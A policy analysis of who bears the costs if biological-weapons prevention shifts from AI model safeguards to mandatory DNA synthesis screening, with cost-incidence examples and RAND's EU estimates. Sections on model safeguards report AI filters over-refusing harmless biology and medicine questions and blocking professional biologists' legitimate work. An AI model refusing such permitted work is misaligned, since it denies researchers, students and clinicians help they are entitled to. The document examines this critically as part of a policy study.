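# Who Bears the Costs When Weapons-Misuse Prevention Shifts from AI Models to Material Controls

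## Moving the point of control from AI models to physical materials

Making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon requires both knowledge and materials. Artificial intelligence mostly affects access to the knowledge, since a capable model can explain a laboratory procedure or find the fault in a failed experiment. AI developers can try to prevent such help with model safeguards, which include training models to refuse certain requests, filtering for misuse, vetting users, and removing dangerous material from the training data. Governments can instead adopt a materials-first policy, which relies mainly on controlling the physical inputs and equipment that a weapon requires and places few or no restrictions on AI models.

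The most important input in biology is synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA that a company makes to order from a sequence the customer supplies. Microbiologists built the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002 at a cost of $300,000. The same genetic material now costs less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide that staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Laboratories buy synthetic nucleic acids for vaccines, diagnostics and gene therapy, so a control on them affects many legitimate researchers for every attacker it might stop.

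### The strong and the moderate argument

The policy writer Dean Ball made the strong form of the argument in early 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, concluding that the risk is best addressed at "almost every part of the production chain other than AI". Ball argued that someone with a recipe for a weapon still needs synthesis machines, a laboratory and practised hands to make it, and that a government can regulate specialised equipment without interfering much with speech or inquiry. Software is too easy to copy to be controlled in the same way. Ball's example was CodonBERT, a language model for designing mRNA sequences, which its developers trained on four graphics processors worth $15,000 to $20,000, or about $1,000 of rented computing. To keep such tools from a determined attacker, a government would have to take open models, scientific data sets and programming libraries off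 the internet. Ball instead proposed export rules for synthesis equipment, mandatory screening of DNA orders, identity checks on customers of data centers and cloud laboratories (automated facilities that run experiments for remote clients), and diplomacy to spread these measures abroad.

One piece of evidence for this argument has weakened. Ball cited a RAND experiment in which teams planning a hypothetical attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. A later trial, which Sentinel Bio co-funded, had 153 novices do eight weeks of laboratory work. Models from mid-2025 gave them no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to synthesize a virus, but participants with access to the models did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, and models have improved a good deal since. The point about enforcement still holds because it never depended on models being weak.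 If anything, it matters more with strong models, because one company may give away what another withheld some months earlier.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that whether a task is harmful depends on context a model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. They therefore put the main defenses downstream of models and, for biology, at procurement and screening. They do not oppose training models to refuse, which they credit with slowing casual attackers. In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that nuclear non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to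 do without, and that AI has no such bottleneck. They also write that building up society's defenses does not impose costs on AI companies. That is true, but somebody has to do the screening, and the same essay lists many things governments would need to fund and coordinate.

The moderate form of the argument relies mainly on material controls and partly on model controls. The Institute for Progress guide states it most fully. Its writers and their research partners spent several months assessing more than 200 other possible control points, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. An attacker who cannot get a particular laboratory mouse can switch to a pathogen that does not require it, but nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA. A DNA order also shows who is buying and what they want to make, which is much of the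 context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make at home. Roughly 200 companies sell it, about 70 percent of them in the United States, China and the European Union. The writers still expect some attackers to get through even if 80 or 90 percent of suppliers screen orders, so they want controls at other points too, including biological AI models. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, takes much the same position and identifies model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical choke points.

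The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) ranks access control, rather than material controls, as the most consequential layer of protection, arguing that it determines whether anyone can enforce the safeguards further down. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how long a restriction on a model can last before an unrestricted equivalent appears.

### The open letter of June 2026

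On June 3, 2026, two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, released an open letter (text in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026) asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026) counted 69 signers that week. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, the Nobel laureate David Baker and other life scientists, and former national security officials. The signers wanted the law to cover companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids and manufacturers of the machines that make them. These suppliers would have to check requests for dangerous sequences, verify that customers are legitimate, and keep records so that investigators could trace material that screening missed.

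Ball and Kapoor signed the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) alongside Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose proposals for regulating AI models Ball had attacked in 2024. They could sign the same text because it describes the evidence on present-day threats as "genuinely mixed" and states that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

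The AI executives were asking for a duty that would fall on other companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting for Fortune, described the threat as one their own technology had helped create. But Emily Leproust of Twist Bioscience and Jason Gammack of Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, even though their firms sell synthetic DNA and would be subject to the duty. Suppliers that screen voluntarily bear a cost that some competitors avoid, and a mandate would end that disadvantage.

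The letter does not propose lifting model safeguards, and the signers who have set out a wider program mostly want both kinds of control. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote the day after signing that screening should be part of a layered defense that includes managed access. That same week, OpenAI published a plan for federal vetting of AI models that was stricter than the one in a recent executive order, Gizmodo reported. Several AI companies had already added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks*. A complete shift, with strict control of materials and no safeguards on models, is therefore an extreme case, but it shows how much of the burden could fall on suppliers, laboratories and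 the public.

### Why the evidence is mostly biological

In *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report on open AI models, the US telecommunications agency NTIA advised analysts to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately. The same applies to costs. Enriched uranium has few lawful buyers, most of them large, while ordinary university laboratories routinely buy DNA, so cost figures from one field are of little use for estimating costs in the other.

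The dispute over AI models is also sharpest in biology. Ben Stewart, in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, notes that the frontier AI companies all name biological risk among their most serious concerns about releasing new models. Biology has a record of material controls to examine, too. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the purchase adequately. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* lists this among the episodes that exposed the weakness of existing safeguards. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on voluntary screening. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, revised it in 2023, and then attached a screening requirement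 to federal research funding. A new executive order overrode that requirement in mid-2025. A further US screening policy followed in November 2026.

The US rules on select agents provide a second source of evidence. Select agents are pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus, that only registered institutions and cleared people may legally hold. The rules have been in force for two decades, long enough for researchers to measure what they cost laboratories.

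### From sequence file to delivered tube

To order DNA, a researcher uploads a text file to a supplier's website, along with details of who is buying. The file spells out the desired molecule in the letters A, C, G and T. According to Eurofins Genomics' *Gene Synthesis Safety & Regulatory Compliance*, that supplier requires an institution name, billing and shipping addresses, an email address and a telephone number. A gene-length order typically costs between $70 and $210.

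The supplier makes two checks before shipping an order. In sequence screening, software compares the order with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In customer screening, the supplier establishes who the buyer is and, where necessary, whether they have a legitimate use for the order. In 2010, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended both checks for every order, with a follow-up if either raised a concern. Under the 2024 federal framework, as the Center for Health Security (2025) explained it to suppliers, a company had to assess every customer's identity but generally had to verify legitimacy only when the order contained a sequence of concern.

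Orders that pass go into production, while flagged orders wait for a person to review them. Another supplier, Elegen, sorts sequences into the consortium's risk levels through automated analysis and manual review, according to its *Biosecurity Screening*. False alarms are common, so the reviewer must decide whether the match is real, and may then check the buyer's publications and institutional affiliation, as well as sanctions lists. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order. HHS also suggested reporting such orders to the FBI, though NSCEB (2024) pointed out that no law required any action at the time. Once an order is cleared, the supplier synthesizes the DNA, checks it for errors and ships it in a small tube. Eurofins will not deliver to a post office box, requires a signature, and keeps the sequence and the customer's details for at least four years.

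Edward You, who represented the FBI in drafting the 2010 guidance, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group had to address both what people were ordering and their intent, but did much less about intent. Judging a customer's intent is also more expensive because it takes skilled people's time, whereas comparing sequences is cheap and can be done with free tools.

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the buyer's laboratory, so no outside company needs to see each sequence. The manufacturer therefore has to build screening into the machine, vet the buyer at the point of sale, or both.

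### Four kinds of cost, and who bears them

The most visible cost of a material control is direct compliance spending on software, reviewers' salaries, audits and secure storage. Next are the days an order waits and the hours staff spend documenting it. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, interviewed suppliers and the scientists who buy from them, and nearly all said that the biggest current cost of screening is uncertainty about what counts as good enough. Scientists could not tell which sequences a given supplier would flag or which documents would clear them. This finding suits the paper's argument for a mandate with clear standards, but it still suggests that spending on software is a poor guide to the total cost.

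Research loss is the value of legitimate research that a control delays, changes, stops or drives abroad. It is counted separately from delay and paperwork, so for a two-week wait it includes only the science lost because of the wait. It is much harder to measure than either, because a project that nobody started leaves little trace. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after a control is in force, roughly the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. No one is billed for this risk, and most of the people who bear it have never bought DNA. A lenient rule can save suppliers and laboratories money while leaving the public with more residual risk.

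The company or person legally required to pay a cost often doesn't end up bearing it. Economists use the term cost incidence for who bears a cost after prices, wages and, in this case, research plans have adjusted. Suppose a supplier sells a gene for $100, and a new law requires it to check each customer by hand. The Institute for Progress guide cites a study that put human review at $14.04 per customer. This example rounds that to $14 and assumes one order per customer. If the supplier raises its price to $109 and absorbs the other $5, the laboratory bears $9 of the $14, or 64 percent, even though the law applies only to suppliers. A laboratory with $1,000 to spend could buy ten genes before and can now buy nine. If it drops the tenth experiment, it also loses research. If a public funder covers the price increase, taxpayers bear that share.

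Buyers and suppliers share the $14, and the side that can less easily change its plans bears more of it. For a small cost in a competitive market, buyers bear a share equal to S / (S + D), where S is the percentage change in the quantity suppliers offer when the price changes by one percent, and D is the percentage change in the quantity buyers want. A laboratory on a fixed DNA budget has a D of 1. With an S of 1.8, its share is 1.8 / 2.8, the 64 percent in the example. Laboratories that could not do without the DNA would have a D near zero and would bear almost the whole cost. In the same study, AI-assisted review cost $1.18 per customer, which leaves much less to divide.

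Costs can also move from buyer to seller. The 2024 framework required recipients of US federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen. At least one supplier in Germany then adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for that funding.

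## What safeguards on AI models cost, and whom a shift would relieve

Safeguards on AI models also cost money, and they delay and obstruct some legitimate research. A policy that relied mainly on material controls would remove part of that burden, a benefit to weigh against any burden it adds for DNA suppliers and laboratories. As with screening, the company that installs a safeguard may pass much of the cost on to others.

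### What developers spend

A misuse filter adds computing every time someone uses the model. Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check the traffic to and from a model against a written set of rules. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attack by human testers but refused many harmless questions and needed a lot of computing. An improved version added 23 percent to computing and refused 0.38 percent of production traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which introduced its successor. The successor adds about 1 percent to computing and refuses far fewer harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It screens every exchange with a probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little computing, and sends only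 the suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

Customers would hardly notice an overhead of 1 percent. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public in 2026, costs $50 per million tokens (word fragments) of output. Even if that whole price went to computing, the filter's share would be about 50 cents. At an overhead of 23 percent, it would have been a little over $9. Computing cost was a reasonable objection to filters in 2025, but it is a weak one now.

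Testing takes more skilled labor. Before the release of Fable 5.1, experts probed the model for help with chemical and biological weapons, and PhD-level biologists worked through a tabletop exercise with AI specialists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes this work but doesn't give its cost. Anthropic also tested its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026 through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding weaknesses, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company has since built an automated system to do similar testing.

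Delay could be the largest cost to a developer, and Anthropic avoided most of it when it launched Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. The model's biology filter could not yet separate harmless questions from dangerous ones with much precision. Waiting for a better filter would have held up the release by "weeks or months", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company instead launched on time, blocked almost all biology requests, and sent the blocked requests to a less capable model, which it calls a fallback. Anthropic could start selling Fable 5 sooner, and programmers and office workers could start using it. The burden fell on people with biology questions, who were mostly left with the less capable model for those questions.

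### Who receives the wrong refusals

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some users said harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter on more detailed rules, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests. The company later described the same 85 percent as a reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, so patients, students and clinicians gained most.

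Professional biologists gained much less. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that Fable models still redirect a large fraction of requests in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design, and advises against using them for professional biology. The filters also scan files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even when the question is harmless. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. If a weaker model then answers, the customer pays for that answer too.

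Average refusal rates hide how unevenly this burden falls. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions at the model's launch, but points out that this average means little to someone whose work triggers the filter. The figure also includes justified blocks as well as mistaken ones. The 0.38 percent refusal rate of the 2025 filters also hides how refusals are distributed. If, for illustration, biologists made 1 percent of all requests and received every refusal, the filter would refuse 38 percent of their requests. A filter aimed at biology will always concentrate its errors on a small group.

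Tests across many models suggest that strict safeguards need not cause this many errors. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological questions, tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless questions. Compliance rates on dangerous questions differed by more than 90 percentage points across models, and a model could refuse more of these without refusing more harmless ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on longer tasks, including legitimate research drawn from published papers, and found that safeguards let some risky work through and blocked some legitimate work.

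How much a wrong refusal hinders a researcher depends on what else they can use. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a blog post on bede.im, the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe asking AI models how saponin, a soap-like compound, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample, a step that helps laboratories sequence the microbes in it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered for $2.15, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered for between 4 and 99 cents. Quick, a molecular biologist, graded the best two open-model answers at 85 percent and Opus 5's at 75 percent. One question graded by one person is not enough to rank the models, but in this case the refusal did little more than make the researchers ask another model.

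Help with protein design is harder to replace. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets. Nearly half of its designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. A biologist limited to Fable 5.1, the public version, cannot count on that help.

The loss from safeguards looks small across science as a whole. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so a difference between their scores should reflect the safeguards. They scored 74.6 and 75.3 percent, respectively, on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That gap could easily be chance, since Anthropic had earlier put the standard error on this benchmark at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model.

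### What vetted access asks of a laboratory

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosen their safeguards for biologists who can show who they are and what they work on. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, so some of the cost falls on public agencies. Scientists admitted to the program can use Mythos 5.2, with prices starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may trouble a company with an unpatented drug candidate. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the records on the customer's own infrastructure. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organizations, so biologists elsewhere could not qualify.

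In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a page about access for selected institutions, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers." Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organization that wants fewer refusals must prove its identity, describe a research purpose that fits its mission, and supply more documents on request. It also needs misconduct policies, controls against insiders abusing their access, and a named person to oversee them. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can end the access without a refund.

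A large drug company probably has most of these arrangements already. A startup with five employees would have to create them, and the work doesn't depend much on how many people use the model. A researcher with no organization cannot apply. Neither OpenAI's terms nor Anthropic's product page gives an approval time or an acceptance rate, so it is hard to estimate how many working hours an application takes.

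Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialized life sciences model, is narrower still. OpenAI released the model to selected enterprise customers in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request access* describes a limited release to eligible institutions and warns that the company may be unable to admit some applicants for now. OpenAI pays the access costs for selected developers working on pandemic defense, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reported. Those developers still have to pass vetting.

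### Data removed from training, and tools with no safeguards

Removing data from training imposes the same loss on vetted and unvetted users, because a developer can switch off a filter for a trusted customer but cannot restore knowledge that the model never acquired. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, designed its training data to exclude viruses known to infect humans, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

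Data filtering probably hurts scientists who study those viruses, including vaccine developers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the same review, researchers used protein language models to predict how well variants of the virus would spread and escape immunity. A model that has learned little about human viruses should be worse at such work. A plant geneticist would probably notice no difference, because Evo 2's data still cover every domain of life. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, who wrote the review, consider data filtering insufficient on its own, so a developer that relies on it may still have to pay for other safeguards.

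Most specialized biological design tools have no safeguards to remove. These are narrower AI systems that predict or design proteins, genes and other biological molecules. Only 3 percent had any safety measures in 2025, according to Stewart, who also cites an investigation by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that rated 13 tools as high-risk, eight of them open-source. The review says 61.5 percent of potentially dangerous tools are fully open-source, which is the same proportion, and both figures probably come from one assessment. That assessment identified 1,107 tools in 76 countries, examined 57 of the most advanced, and found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was.

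A materials-first policy would therefore save the makers of these tools very little now, but it would spare them future restrictions. Many of the tools come from academic groups, and a requirement to vet every user could be a serious expense for them.

### Who gains if developers drop the safeguards

The companies that sell access to the most capable models would gain the most from a shift. Lower computing costs would be a minor part of that gain. The companies could also release models without waiting for a precise biology filter, stop vetting biologists, and sell their best models to every drug company and university laboratory. Anthropic describes biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good, yet it advises professional biologists against using its main public models for their work.

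Much of the safety spending would continue, however. Anthropic also checks Fable traffic for attempts to build cyberattack tools, requests about developing frontier AI, and distillation, in which someone extracts a model's capabilities to train another. Those filters would still need staff and computing, so dropping the biology filter might save less than the 1 percent overhead. The company would also keep testing whether its models follow instructions, resist manipulation and stay within users' limits. Tests for chemical weapons would continue unless the policy covered those too. So would some biological testing, because a company that sells a model for protein design has to find out how well it designs proteins.

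Publishers of open-weight models have less to gain. They cannot run a filter on a model that someone else has downloaded, and several of their models already answer questions that Claude refuses. Constantinides and Quick advise researchers in fields that trigger Anthropic's filter to keep a backup model, and any of the four open models in their test could have filled that role. If Claude stopped refusing, those models would lose that advantage. Their publishers would benefit from a materials-first policy mainly if the alternative were a law requiring safeguards on every model, which might stop them from releasing their most capable systems.

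General users would get fewer interruptions when they ask about symptoms or homework. The August 2026 update already removed most of these interruptions from Fable, so the remaining gain is modest. Like everyone else, general users would also bear any added risk from models that help an attacker.

### Refusals compared with purchase checks

Dropping model safeguards would spare biologists refusals by AI models and would not in itself add supplier checks, which most suppliers already carry out. Laboratories would pay more only if governments tightened screening to compensate, as a materials-first policy implies.

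The two controls also affect different people. A bioinformatician who analyzes virus genomes on a computer may encounter refusals every week but never order DNA, and would only benefit from the shift. A laboratory that orders hundreds of genes a year and seldom asks an AI model about them would face more checks and gain little. A virologist who does both could ask questions freely but would still have to justify any order containing a sequence of concern.

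A refusal usually comes from an automated filter that has little information about the user. A researcher whose harmless question is refused can rephrase it or try another model within minutes. A purchase check happens less often and concerns a particular molecule, and a human reviewer can investigate the buyer. It also requires less of the customer than OpenAI's vetted access, which adds insider-risk controls and an indemnity.

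To estimate the tradeoff roughly, suppose a wrong refusal wastes five minutes of a researcher's time at $60 an hour, or $5. Suppose also that the supplier passes on the full cost of the human review described earlier, $14.04 per customer. The laboratory would then save money if each additional review replaced at least three wrong refusals. With AI-assisted review at $1.18, replacing one would be enough. These figures leave out the wait for a flagged order, which can hold up an experiment, and the research lost when a model refuses work that no other model can do.

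## How the type of rule divides the costs

A government that wants suppliers to screen DNA orders can publish voluntary guidance, require recipients of public research funding to buy from suppliers that screen, or require every supplier in its market to screen. The check on a given order may be the same under all three, including the software, but they differ in which buyers can avoid paying for it, and this largely determines who pays.

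### Which buyers can avoid the cost

The United States began with guidance, and the UK government issued its own in 2024, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. No EU law requires screening either, according to RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026). The study cites a global map of 1,000 DNA synthesis companies. The mapmakers found that 69 screen and 16 do not, but knew little about the rest. Five large firms earn 45 to 50 percent of the world's gene synthesis revenue, and all five belong to the suppliers' screening consortium. Under guidance, large suppliers probably pay for most of the screening, while small ones can save money by skipping it.

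A supplier that screens by choice has trouble passing the cost on, because many buyers will leave if a rival sells the same gene unscreened for less. D is therefore high in the formula S / (S + D). If D is 5, say, and S is still 1.8, buyers bear 1.8 / 6.8, or 26 percent, of the cost of a $14 review. They pay less than $4, and the supplier absorbs the remaining $10 or so.

A mandate removes unscreened DNA from the market, so buyers who dislike the price can only buy less. Laboratories on a fixed DNA budget then again bear the 64 percent share from the earlier example. More than $5 of the cost moves to them, even if the law names only the supplier. This gives the suppliers whose executives signed the open letter another reason to want a mandate, because they could keep doing their current checks and recover more of the cost from customers.

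Under a funding condition, grant holders must buy screened DNA, which puts them in much the same position as buyers under a mandate, but privately funded laboratories can still buy unscreened DNA. A supplier that screens only grant holders' orders will charge grant holders for the screening. A supplier that screens every order, perhaps because running two systems is awkward, will try to spread the cost over all its customers, so a private company may help pay for a rule that does not cover it. Because grant holders pay with public money, part of the cost returns to the agency that set the condition, which either awards larger grants or gets less research for the same grant.

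### The US funding condition

The first US funding condition barely took effect. Federal agencies were due to apply it from April 26, 2025, according to *Customers* (2024), a guide for buyers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Nine days later, an executive order required them to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The rule was also light, since suppliers declared their own compliance and a buyer could meet the condition by finding that declaration on the supplier's website. Suppliers had to check orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the DNA sequence), and the Center for Health Security told them they could choose their own software. Meeting the condition probably took little more than some of a university purchasing office's time.

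The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. It comes into full force in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary by two biosecurity staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers from certified companies, which the policy calls Adherent Suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check who its customers are, report flagged orders to the federal authorities, and keep records for at least eight years, twice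 the minimum that Eurofins promises now.

Suppliers can meet these requirements alone or with other companies, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an explainer for research institutions. A small supplier might therefore pay an outside screener by the order and avoid the fixed cost of building and certifying its own system. The Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of certified suppliers, so buyers will not have to judge suppliers' claims themselves.

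Buyers take on legal risk. A violation can end funding immediately and make the violator ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A medical school that receives $100 million a year in federal grants would lose $500 million in a five-year exclusion. If its lawyers put the chance of that at one in 10,000 each year, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, and the school has reason to spend up to that amount on purchasing controls, however little DNA it buys. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects the policy to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science.

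NIST has the longest list of duties. It must write the standards for screening, verify the screeners, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, test screeners and suppliers with mock attacks, and standardize how companies report. The policy makes all of this "subject to the availability of funding." Drew Endy of Stanford University told Science that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. If NIST falls behind, suppliers will have few verified screeners to use, and grant holders may have few certified suppliers to buy from when the deadline comes. The government's savings would then lead to higher prices and longer waits for laboratories.

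For benchtop synthesizers, the burden falls first on manufacturers. They must redesign their machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use, and they must maintain a link to a screener. The rule does not cover machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but does not require them, so owners do not have to give up their old machines, which may even become more valuable to them.

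The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal money. A supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening, as NTI points out, and can undercut suppliers that do. A later administration can also rewrite the policy, as happened to the 2024 framework, so a supplier that spends heavily on certification may not earn the money back before the rule changes.

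### Mandates before Congress and in the EU

Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole US market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in early 2026. A bipartisan group of House members introduced H.R. 10197 on August 31, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November. NTI, which campaigns for a mandate, wants Congress to merge the bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. The sponsors would have to reintroduce them, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* names congressional gridlock as one of the main obstacles, despite support from both parties and industry.

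NTI's preferred text would apply to every supplier and reseller, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. The Department of Commerce would have a year to write the rules, and NIST would test the screeners. Under such a law, private laboratories could no longer save money by buying from suppliers that don't screen, so they would pay what grant holders pay.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a screening mandate as part of the European Biotech Act. An annex lists sensitive technologies and synthetic sequences that would be controlled, according to an opinion by the EU's Economic and Social Committee, EESC (2026). The mandate is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve the act. In June 2026 health ministers agreed a position on a companion directive about genetically modified microorganisms but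 held only a first debate on the act itself, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported. Parliament voted on the microorganism rules in November, according to *GM microbes* (2026) by the campaign group Save Our Seeds.

The open letter asked Congress to put the duty on suppliers. The European mandate that RAND modeled would also bind customers. Universities would have to use compliant suppliers, keep registers of sequences of concern where required, and cooperate with inspectors. RAND's estimate of what researchers would pay may therefore be too high for a law that binds only suppliers. RAND worked out the customers' duties by analogy with EU rules on explosives precursors, money laundering and exports, because the Biotech Act's scope and enforcement were still unsettled.

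### How RAND divides the costs

The RAND study, published in March 2026, compares guidance, a funding condition and a mandate with current practice in the EU over ten years. It covers orders longer than 50 base pairs and counts only the costs and benefits that each rule would add. The model has more than 200 uncertain inputs, including the number of orders, the minutes a reviewer spends on each flagged order, and the yearly chance of a pandemic. RAND simulated 1,000 scenarios, each time drawing a value for every input from its plausible range, and averaged the expected costs and benefits.

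The table gives the average annual costs over the ten years, in millions of euros. The percentages are each item's share of the costs under that type of rule, and the totals are RAND's own rounded figures.

| Cost | Guidance | Funding condition | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' screening | 7.9 (21%) | 37 (27%) | 270 (40%) |
| Research loss | 1.4 (4%) | 51 (37%) | 310 (46%) |
| Researchers' compliance | 17 (45%) | 34 (25%) | 69 (10%) |
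| Member states | 11 (29%) | 15 (11%) | 17 (3%) |
| EU bodies | 0.3 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 1.5 (0.2%) |
| Total | 38 | 140 | 660 |

A mandate costs almost five times as much as a funding condition, but researchers' own compliance costs only twice as much. Compliance therefore makes up about 10 percent of the total under a mandate and 25 percent under a condition. It consists of learning the rules, changing how the laboratory buys, and keeping documents, which take about as long for someone who orders ten genes as for someone who orders a hundred. RAND uses the same compliance cost per researcher for both types of rule and, for the condition, multiplies it by the proportion of researchers covered, which the figures imply is about half. A researcher covered by the condition would therefore do as much paperwork as under a mandate, and only those not covered would save on compliance.

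National governments save almost nothing by choosing the weaker rule, because they need staff to advise and inspect in either case. Even so, public bodies pay only about 3 percent of the cost of a mandate and 12 percent of the cost of a condition. If the proportions are at all similar in the US, the funding that NIST may not receive is small compared with the costs that suppliers and laboratories could face without it.

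Suppliers' costs rise sevenfold between the condition and the mandate for two reasons. The mandate brings many more orders under screening, and RAND assumes that suppliers pay indirect costs, for lawyers, management time and internal controls, only when screening is a legal duty. RAND bases its estimate of these costs on a Canadian government study, which found that labor productivity fell by 0.087 percent for every 1 percent rise in the intensity of compliance costs. RAND infers that a mandate's indirect costs are one to three times its direct costs, so they make up between half and three-quarters of what suppliers pay to screen orders under the mandate.

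A funding condition would very likely involve some such costs too, at least in its US form. In RAND's version, suppliers vouch for themselves, as they did under the 2024 framework. Under NSTM-6, suppliers need a verified screener and a place on a federal list, and their customers risk exclusion from federal funding. Suppliers and customers would surely both consult lawyers. RAND's €140 million figure therefore probably fits the abandoned US framework better than its replacement, and the cost gap between a strict condition and a mandate may be much narrower than in the table.

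### Who bears the research loss

Research loss is the largest item under both binding rules, and part of it comes from suppliers becoming more cautious. According to RAND, they now reject fewer than one order in 100,000 after screening. A supplier that screens voluntarily faces no legal risk if it lets a doubtful order through. Once it can face penalties for shipping an order it should have refused, but not for refusing a harmless one, refusing is safer. After asking compliance staff at screening companies what they expected, RAND concluded that suppliers would wrongly reject between 0.01 and 0.11 percent of orders. The upper figure is about one order in 900, at least 100 times the current rate.

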